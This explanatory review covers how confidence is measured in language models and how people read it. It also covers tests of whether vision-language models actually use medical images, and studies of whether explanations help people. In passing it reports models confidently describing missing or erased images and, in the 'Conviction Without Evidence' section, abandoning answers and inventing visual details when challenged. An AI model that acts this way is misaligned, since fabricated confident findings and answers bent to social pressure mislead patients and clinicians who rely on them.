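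Reading a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words takes only one run, but providers of closed models often withhold those probabilities. The method also works poorly for free text. "Yes, you may" and "That's allowed" can mean the same thing but split the probability between them, so a low figure may reflect only the choice of wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true or false, and reading the probability of "true".

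A simpler method is to prompt the model for a confidence level, either as a number, such as 80%, or as a phrase, such as "I'm fairly sure". This works with any model, but the result is generated text, like a self-explanation, and may not match the model's internal probabilities.

Software can also put the same question to the model several times and count the answers. If seven out of ten are B, the confidence in B is 70%. Ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one. If the answers are free text, the software must group those that mean the same thing before counting them. The model can also make the same mistake in all ten runs.

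### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) · |conf(*B*ₘ) − acc(*B*ₘ)|

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, conf is the average confidence in the bin and acc is the share of its answers that are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

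| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 60 | 0.90 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Low confidence | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, so the model's confidence is off by 11 percentage points on average. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, but the ECE does not show the direction of these errors.

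A score with a low ECE can still be useless for deciding which answers to doubt. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero, but it gives its right and wrong answers the same score. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the right answer has the higher confidence in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83, compared with about 0.5 for random scores.

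### Stated confidence in 2026

How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends on both the model and the task. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six models answered 102 questions about charts and tables and stated their confidence from 0 to 100:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9 | 97.1% |
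| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3 | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 89.9 | 96.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6 | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7 | 94.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 84.3% |

Four models were right more often than they had stated, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro was clearly overconfident. GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here, but its stated confidence hardly changed on harder questions, where a user would most need it to. When it had to combine facts from several finance documents, it still stated about 98% confidence, but it was right 82.9% of the time when it received only the relevant documents and 78.9% when they were mixed in with others. The finance test is small, with 41 questions that each model answered three times per condition.

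Averages like these can hide errors that cancel out, but ECE would reveal them. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had a lower error than any of the models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for the best three models in a test on proofs. GPT-5.2's error was only 0.008 at its highest level of confidence, so a user could have relied on its stated confidence only at that level. Gemini 3.1's error at the highest level was 0.12.

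Terranova and colleagues compared ways of obtaining confidence from 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated answers, phrases, and stated numbers. When stating numbers, the models tended to give multiples of five, and some gave a confidence below 25% in an answer chosen from four options, which is lower than the accuracy of random guessing. Token probabilities lost their advantage when the models answered in free text. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.537, compared with 0.490 for phrases. Both errors are too high for a user to rely on the confidence given.

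Larger models were better calibrated, and calibration was better in English than in German, Italian, Japanese, Chinese or Hindi. The difference between English and French was not statistically significant. These results may not hold for the much larger commercial models, but they are a reason not to assume that a confidence score tested in English works equally well in other languages.

### What readers take from the answer

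Most users never see a probability and have to judge the model's confidence from its wording. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reported an early experiment on this. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that there was uncertainty had less effect.

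Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's confidence reaches the reader. They used three models that are now old, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o (in its mini version), and 301 participants:

1. The researchers read the model's confidence in its answer from token probabilities.
2. The model wrote an explanation of the answer.
3. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

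The calibration gap is the difference between the calibration error of people's estimates and that of the model's confidence. The discrimination gap is the corresponding difference in AUC. One group of 122 people saw the model's default explanations. The other 179 saw explanations that the researchers had asked the model to write in different lengths and to open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

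| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, people with default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, people with matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, people with default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, people with matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

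With default explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the calibration gap was 0.160 and the discrimination gap was 0.162. When the explanations' wording matched the model's confidence, the gaps narrowed to 0.046 and 0.057, respectively.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a short statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", and the analysis found moderate evidence that the two do not differ. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may be partly responsible, because people tend to prefer long and detailed explanations.

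The overestimation may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini answered only 63% of the experiment's questions correctly, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated it. The choice of questions does not explain the discrimination gap, since the models' own probabilities separated right from wrong answers on the same questions.

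The evidence that matched wording helps also comes from a simulation. Participants saw the three openings regardless of the model's confidence, and the researchers later kept only the cases in which the opening happened to match the confidence. They chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649. These results are still better than with default explanations, but the improvement is smaller than with the chosen cut-offs.

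Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to find a better one. When users lack that knowledge, a warning helps only if they can look the answer up, ask someone else or put off the decision.

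### What "very likely" means

Matching the wording to the model's confidence requires phrases that mean the same thing to the model and the reader. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected 115 such phrases from earlier psychological research, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. They then had models use phrases of this kind in their answers and calculated what value each phrase would need in order to best predict whether the answer was right. These are some of their results for GPT-4o on science questions:

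| Phrase | Probability it suggests to people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92.0% | 67.7% |
| Confident | 90.0% | 83.9% |
| Very likely | 85.3% | 35.5% |
| Likely | 65.5% | 0.0% |
| I think | 63.0% | 71.0% |

"Very likely" sounds much more certain to readers than "I think", but GPT-4o's answers were correct less often with "very likely" than with "I think". One possible reason is that the model used "very likely" only for questions that were difficult for it.

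The exact fitted values may be unreliable, because the fitting used only 300 questions from each dataset, which leaves few examples of the rarer phrases. "Very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" all got exactly the same value, and it is hard to believe that an answer containing "likely" is never right. The finding that the fitted values predict correctness better than the human ones is more secure, because it held across models and datasets. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's phrases had an AUC of 0.41 with their human meanings, which is worse than chance, and about 0.6 with the fitted values. The phrases therefore contained some information, but readers would have needed a conversion table for that model to use it.

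People also differ in how much confidence they think a phrase expresses. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten people in each of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that a phrase could express. The ranges averaged 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the weakest phrases than most others did, and Japanese speakers read less into the strongest.

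A model may be able to put a probability into words even if it is bad at judging how likely it is to be right. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026), nine models received 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood, and chose a phrase for each from a fixed list. GPT-5.4's choices were on average within 8 percentage points of the values experts assign to the phrases. For most of the other models, which were much smaller, the average error was between 24 and 41 points.

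The models also had to describe how uncertain the estimate itself was. A 5% risk of flooding can come from estimates that are all close to 5% or from estimates that vary widely, and a town deciding whether to build a barrier would want to know which. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the phrases followed the numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty. The uncertainty score rose to 0.57 with another measure of spread. The models mostly chose middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the numbers were. Giving them the summary statistics did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

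### One score or many

A single score for a long answer does not show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, with answers by GPT-4o mini, of which four were right and four wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. There were four groups of 48:

- One group saw no uncertainty.
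- One saw a bar with a single percentage for the whole answer, which the model had stated.
- One saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- One saw the answer with uncertain words in red, based on token probabilities.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
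| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

People who saw marks on words agreed with the model significantly more often than people who saw no uncertainty. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the model was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these changes nearly cancel out in overall accuracy. If people behaved the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 84% with the marks and 79% without them, but only because they followed the model more often, not because they recognized its mistakes.

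Marking a few low-probability words in red may make the rest of the text look reliable, but a model can assign a high probability to every word in a false sentence. Some participants found that the marks showed them where to check, while others called them visual noise.

The diagram of reasoning steps did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People who saw it searched the web in 24.7% of cases, compared with 34.2% without any uncertainty display. They also opened links less often, though the paper's figures for links differ between analyses, so the direction of this effect is more reliable than its size. People who saw the diagram were less confident in their own answers, as were those who saw a single percentage. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a form of checking. Warren and colleagues similarly found that people opened less of the evidence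 when they saw an explanation.

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The percentages were not calibrated, and some participants noticed that they did not match the quality of the answers, so more accurate scores might have worked better. The displays also differed in layout as well as level of detail, and two different methods produced the scores. The experiment therefore compares three realistic designs, but it cannot show that detail alone caused the differences between groups.

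### Saying what the doubt is about

A user who sees only a confidence score of 60% can't tell what would settle the question. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement lowers blood pressure, and the model has found one trial that showed a drop and another that showed none. If the user knows that the trials disagree, they can compare the trials' size and quality. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CLUE that writes explanations of such disagreements for claims with two or three pieces of evidence.

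CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty about whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The measure is entropy, which is highest when all the options are equally probable:

*u* = −Σ *p*ᵢ · log *p*ᵢ

The uncertainty score *u* is about 0.39 when the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and about 1.05, close to the maximum of 1.10, when they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. CLUE then uses attention weights to find pairs of phrases that are linked in the model's processing, and another model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. Finally, the original model receives the three most important pairs and explains how they affect its certainty.

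People rated these explanations as more helpful and informative than those from an ordinary prompt. To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the input and checked whether the explanations mentioned the words that had changed the model's uncertainty. The correlation was slightly negative with the ordinary prompt, between −0.13 and −0.03. With CLUE it was higher but still weak, at most 0.102. The explanations also left out more than half of the phrase pairs they were supposed to cover. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, explanations of this kind made no significant difference to people's decisions.

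When an answer is long, users also have to decide what to check first. The U-Lens system (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) marks doubtful words, sentences and passages, as well as statements that seem to conflict, and lists them by priority. When the user selects one, a card shows what might be wrong and how to check it, for instance by searching the web for a date or asking a follow-up question about a vague term.

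Eighteen people tried U-Lens and a simpler display that labeled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. With each display, they had five checks to use while preparing an AI-written text for a teammate. U-Lens reduced the average time from 28.8 to 22.3 minutes, and the average number of checks spent on statements without errors from 1.75 to 0.13. Participants judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, but this difference was not statistically significant. They chose the main action U-Lens recommended in only 43 of 90 checks, so they were not simply following its advice.

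The comparison does not show which feature helped, because U-Lens added the ranking, the finer marks and the cards together. Six participants worried that the marks broke up their reading or drew attention away from the rest of the text. One said they would never check an error in a sentence that U-Lens had left unmarked. The count of wasted checks does not include such unchecked errors, because it covers only the statements that people chose to check.

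## Explaining suggestions based on images

If the person with the spot on their forearm sends a photograph, the model may write that the spot has an even border and a single color. They can check this by looking at their arm. Most patients could not check a description of a chest X-ray, and the description alone does not show whether the model got it from the image.

In a common design, an image reaches the language model in three steps:

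1. An encoder, a neural network for images, divides the picture into a grid of small squares and turns each square into a list of numbers.
2. A smaller network converts these lists into the same format as the words of a prompt. The results are image tokens. A grid of 24 by 24 squares gives 576 of them.
3. The language model processes the image tokens together with the question and writes an answer.

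The language model may also be able to answer from the question alone, because it has learned from text what skin spots and X-rays usually show. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) measures a model's use of images by the average difference between its outputs when the question stays the same and the image changes:

*G* = E[ KL( p(answer | *Q*, *V*) ‖ p(answer | *Q*, *V*′) ) ]

Here *Q* is the question, *V* and *V*′ are the two images, and KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. A model that ignores images has *G* = 0. If the questions in the training data predict the answers almost as well alone as with the images, this model scores almost as well in training as one that uses them. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two models.

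### Descriptions of missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, without supplying the images. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing skin photographs, melanoma was among its most common answers. A patient whose photograph fails to upload could therefore get an alarming diagnosis.

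On six standard tests of image and video understanding, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images or videos. A small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray test, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. These results show that neither a detailed description nor a correct answer proves that a model used the image. They partly reflect badly designed tests whose questions give away the answers, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

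### Boxes, heatmaps and close-ups

Visual explanations link a suggestion to a part of the image. They differ in how closely they are connected to the computation that produced the suggestion.

| Explanation | How it is made | What the user sees | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written findings | The model writes them like any other text | "Even border, single color" | The words may come from the question or from typical cases |
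| Boxes and points | The model writes coordinates, and the interface draws them | A rectangle or dot on the image | The place may be right but have played no part in the answer |
| Attention heatmap | Software reads how strongly the model draws on each image token | Colors over the image | As with text, a high weight does not prove an effect on the answer |
| Gradient heatmap | Software calculates how the answer's score would respond to small changes in image features | Colors over the image | It shows where a feature is but not what the model took it for |
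| Occlusion map | Software covers one region at a time and records how the output changes | The regions whose loss mattered most | The patch itself may disturb the model |
| Close-ups during reasoning | The model uses a tool to enlarge or mark a region and receives the result as a new image | A series of cut-outs | They show what the model received but not how it read it |

A box marking part of an image may have been added after the text was written. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes a system that alternates between boxes and reasoning. One of its prompts instructs a language model to insert boxes into existing reasoning without changing the wording. In examples made this way, the boxes cannot have influenced the reasoning, although a reader would naturally assume that the inspection came first.

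Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, works on the feature maps of an image network. Each map is a grid of values that shows where the network detected a certain feature. Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, give the calculation:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) · Σᵢⱼ ∂*y* / ∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · *A*ₖ)

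Here *A*ₖ is the map of feature *k*, *y* is the score for the diagnosis, and *Z* is the number of cells in the grid. The weight αₖ is positive if more of the feature would raise the score. Suppose two features have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. A cell where their values are 3 and 2 gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0. If the second value were 8, the sum would be −0.5 and the heatmap would show zero, so strong evidence against the diagnosis looks the same as an irrelevant part of the image.

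The heatmap may also reflect a different network from the one that wrote the answer. In Khan and colleagues' system, Grad-CAM runs on DenseNet-121, an image classifier, while Qwen2-VL writes the answer.

### Blank and swapped images

A simple test of visual grounding is to replace the image and see whether the answer changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) asked three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 400 medical questions, pairing each in turn with the real image, a grey image and a random image from the same test. They defined image sensitivity as the share of answers that changed when the random image replaced the real one. They also counted the responses that described something visible but gave the same answer with both images.

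Rewarding the model for correct answers to questions about images raised its accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8% but lowered its image sensitivity from 48.2% to 39.8%. In 38% to 43% of responses, depending on the version of the model, it made visual claims but gave the same answer when the image was swapped for another patient's. Zafar and colleagues call these claims ungrounded, which is too strong, because the answer should sometimes stay the same, such as when the question is whether the liver looks normal and both patients have normal livers.

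In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by swapping the X-ray for one from another patient, for whom the right answer is either the same (a matching swap) or the opposite (an opposite swap). They tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Three multimodal models, Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5, changed 48% to 54% of their correct answers after an opposite swap and 22% to 26% after a matching one. These three used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the new X-ray supported the opposite answer. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question. Mistral Small 4 changed its answers about equally often after both kinds of swap.

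Blank or irrelevant images are an easier test. When the researchers showed Gemma 4 a photograph of a cat instead of an X-ray, it usually declined to answer because there was no chest to examine. A model that does this may still rely on guesswork when it is given an X-ray.

### Erasing the evidence

Swapping a whole X-ray changes everything in it, including the patient's build and any medical devices. In the most precise recent test, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, change only the abnormality. For one image from a colonoscopy, the test works as follows:

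1. The researchers take an image in which an expert has outlined a polyp, and ask the model, "Is there a polyp in this image?"
2. In one copy, software fills in the polyp to match the surrounding tissue. The right answer is now no.
3. In a control copy, the same software fills in an area of the same shape elsewhere. The polyp is still there, so the right answer is still yes.
4. The model answers the same question about each copy.

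The score is the evidence sensitivity gap:

gap = P(denied | erased) − P(denied | control)

A finding counts as "denied" if the model's output reports it absent or refers the case to someone else. If a model denies the polyp in 60 of 100 images where it was erased and in 10 of 100 control images, the gap is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. The gap is 0 both for a model that always answers yes (0 − 0) and for one that answers no whenever it detects editing (1 − 1). The test needs the control images because the second model would otherwise score 1.

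Gurram and colleagues ran the test on 219 images with abnormalities, from colonoscopies, X-rays, ultrasound and other scans. They also used 288 unedited images without abnormalities. These are the results for seven of the nine commercial models:

| Model | Correct when the abnormality was there | Reported it after erasure | Reported one in unedited normal images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
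| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

The models were about equally accurate when the abnormality was present, so measuring ordinary accuracy alone would have missed most of the differences between them. None of the nine reported a finding in a plain grey image. However, they could ask for a better image, an option Asadi and colleagues did not offer in *Mirage*, so the apparent improvement since then may partly reflect that difference.

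The models could also enlarge a region or adjust the contrast before answering. In a smaller test, three models still reported 37% to 66% of the erased abnormalities, whether they had these tools, more reasoning or a higher image resolution. A close-up in a reasoning trace therefore doesn't guarantee that the model read the region correctly.

Some of these answers may have been reasonable, because the software did not always remove every sign of the abnormality. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist examined 36 of the erased images and still saw the abnormality in 16. On the 20 they accepted as clear, the nine models still reported it 43.3% of the time, though with so few images the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 56%. About half of the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, so "yes" could also have been correct if the image contained another one.

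The researchers then trained a small model on edited images of this kind, and it reported only 9.6% of the erased abnormalities. On 103 pairs of unedited frames from colonoscopy videos, one with a polyp and one without, it did no better than before the training. A later version, which was also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a new hospital. A developer who trains a model to pass one grounding test should therefore check it with another.

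### Comparing the model's region with an expert's

Researchers can also compare the region a model draws on with the region an expert has marked. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the attention ratio for this in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*. The ratio is the attention inside the expert's box divided by what the box would get if attention were spread evenly. If a box covers 36 of 576 image tokens, or 6.25%, and receives 12.5% of the attention, the ratio is 2.

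Liu and colleagues tested eight medical models, including LLaVA-Med, HuatuoGPT-Vision and VILA-M3, on about 28,000 questions whose answers depended on a marked region of the image. All eight models' attention matched the marked regions less well on medical images than on everyday photographs. The researchers also blocked the models' attention to regions that seemed irrelevant. This improved accuracy on six medical tests without further training, which suggests that the misplaced attention had caused some of the errors.

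Lotfinia and colleagues covered the region in the expert's box with a black rectangle. This changed between 18% and 34% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image. Covering an equal area in a comparable place changed between 10% and 15%, so some of the effect came from the marked region itself.

A model can get a low figure on this test even if it used the evidence. Two radiologists took the same test on 100 X-rays, and covering the box changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers but only 13% of the other's. Some conditions show up in several places, and the boxes are open to dispute. When two radiologists rated 120 of them, one judged that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 47 did. A box that differs from an expert's may therefore be reasonable.

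### Confidence, persistence and fluency

Users can't run most of these tests, so they may look for signs in the answer itself, but confidence is a poor sign. Gemma 4's confidence averaged 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the researchers covered the box, and 99.7% for those that did not.

A user might also challenge the model, expecting it to keep an answer more often if the answer came from the image. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conviction Without Evidence* with 60 questions from the Italian state examination for doctors, each with either the real image or a white placeholder. When they only asked whether it was sure, a leading commercial model, which they do not name, changed 62.5% of its answers with the real image and 51.8% with the placeholder. When they claimed that three specialists agreed on a different answer, it changed 94.4% and 98.1%. A second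 model, tested on a subset of the questions, changed far fewer answers (34.2% and 36.8%), but it also kept its answers about as often with the placeholder as with the real image. The study is too small to rule out a modest difference.

The unnamed model identified the image as blank in 35 of the 60 questions but answered 29 of these anyway. In one case it correctly responded that it could not see a heart tracing. When asked to reconsider, it described an irregular rhythm. Two turns later it responded that the image seemed empty, then gave yet another answer. Asking "Are you sure?" can thus lead the model to make up new visual details.

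Coherent reasoning is also a poor sign that a model has read an image correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Source-Grounded Framework for Constructing and Evaluating Progressive Multimodal Diagnostic Dialogues*, gave o4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the details of 24 published cases in stages, including the images. A judge model rated the coherence of their reasoning at 4.54 and 4.29 out of 5, but only 12% and 6% of the image findings they reported matched findings in the published articles. The share that was correct is probably higher, because an article doesn't mention everything in an image. Even dialogues that a language model wrote from the articles' own findings scored only 62%, but the gap between 62% and 12% is probably too large to be explained by differences in wording.

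Multimodal models can make more errors from misreading the image than from faulty logic. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists traced most wrong diagnoses to visual features that the models had missed or misread. Notes from the referring doctor improved accuracy, but the models often relied too heavily on notes that were incomplete or misleading.

### Beyond medical images

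Performance varies widely across other kinds of images. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), models compared original images with edited versions, and GPT-5 was right in 86.3% of industrial cases, 39.9% of medical cases and 26.7% of cases that required counting.

The evidence on documents and video is more limited. Asadi and colleagues found that models invented license plates and expiration dates when the picture was missing, so a number that a model reads from a scanned form needs checking against the form. Two of their six tests used video, and models answered many of those questions without seeing the video. A time stamp could help a viewer find the moment a model describes, but like a box, it would not prove that the model had used that part of the video. Asadi and colleagues did not test audio, but a comparable test would replace a recording with silence or with a recording that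 has a different right answer.

### What clinicians do with visual explanations

Physicians and medical students found boxes easier to understand than heatmaps in Wagner and Schlippe's (2026) *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The 33 participants saw diagnoses of chest X-rays with different explanations and rated how understandable they were on a five-point scale. A box with a written report scored 4.18, a box alone 3.67, no explanation 3.24 and a heatmap 2.73. But half of the participants trusted wrong diagnoses across all the formats. Even with the box and report, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were wrong and another 20% were partly wrong. Each person saw only one right and one wrong diagnosis per format, and some of the explanations were mock-ups, so the study can't reliably rank the formats by how well they help people catch errors.

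A larger experiment did find a difference. In *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays, with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came with a written explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, both or neither. Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance, and adding the heatmap reduced it. The combination was the most useful format overall. The model was purpose-built and would now count as old, and its heatmaps came from a grid of only 7 by 7 cells.

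The effect also depended on whether the explanation was factually correct, which three radiologists had rated separately from the advice. An explanation full of errors helped people reject wrong advice but put them off right advice. A mostly correct explanation made wrong advice more convincing. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and its highly rated explanations led participants to agree. An explanation might describe a real shadow accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, so checking the description is only part of checking the diagnosis.

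Medical training changes how people respond to written explanations. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a multimodal model's written explanations with heatmaps and similar images. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, almost 800 people took part, from lay people to primary care physicians. When the AI was right, the model's explanations improved lay people's accuracy by about 13%, more than any other format. But persuasive explanations made lay people more likely to trust the AI when it was wrong.

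The physicians were harder to mislead, but the explanations did not clearly help them. Digital Health Insights reports that their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier study of skin cancer, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), found that explanations raised clinicians' trust and confidence but not their accuracy.

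In the later study, Xu and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people in both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first.

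## When explanations improve decisions and when they do not

A suggestion often improves a decision by itself, so the fair test of an explanation is whether people decide better with it than with the suggestion alone. Cohen and colleagues measured the two effects separately in a study of visual puzzles. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, and 27 master's students picked the missing panel from eight options. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the model's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the areas that had most affected the model's answer.

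Seeing the model's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and adding an explanation left it at 48.8%. Their average confidence on a five-point scale barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations didn't help them catch the model's mistakes either. When the model was wrong, 33.7% of their answers were right both before and after the explanation. The students' confidence in their first answer mattered much more than the explanations did. The least confident switched to the model's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident.

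### Puzzles and legal reasoning

In two larger studies by the same team, each participant saw only one kind of help, with 20 people in each group. In one study, 100 students solved visual puzzles, and in the other, 80 answered LSAT questions. Everyone worked on ten hard items and earned money for each correct answer. The model got six of the ten right.

| Task | Shown with the model's answer | Agreement rate | Error recovery | Accuracy | Accuracy with a 90% model |
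|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 77.4% |
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 72.0% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | 59.0% |
| LSAT | ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| LSAT | Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 65.1% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |

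The reported accuracies all match the formula for joint accuracy. The right-hand column applies the same two rates to a model that is right 90% of the time.

On the puzzles, students were right 24.6% of the time without a model and 53.5% of the time when they saw only its answer. Showing explanations, heatmaps or probabilities did not raise accuracy significantly further. Students repaired 13 of 80 errors with written explanations and 30 of 80 with probabilities, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .055). An earlier version of the paper, *The Persuasion Paradox*, concluded more strongly that showing probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery than explanations did.

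The two puzzle groups also got answers from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied those with written explanations, and DCNet, a network built for such puzzles, supplied those with probabilities. The researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group to get six right answers and four wrong ones, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot. Even if the rates are accurate and people behaved the same way with other models, probabilities would be the better choice only when the model is right less than about 72% of the time. Above that, people would do better with written explanations, because these led them to reject fewer correct answers.

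The best result on the puzzles, 69.5% accuracy, came from a rule that the researchers applied afterwards to the probability group's answers. The rule accepts the model's answer if its probability is more than ten percentage points above that of the next option, and otherwise keeps the student's. Nobody has tried it on a new group of people.

On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT's explanations led students to follow more of the right answers and correct more of the wrong ones. This is the clearest success for written explanations in any of these experiments. The evidence for higher accuracy is stronger than the evidence for correcting wrong answers, because the paper reports the same test statistic for both, and one is probably a copying error.

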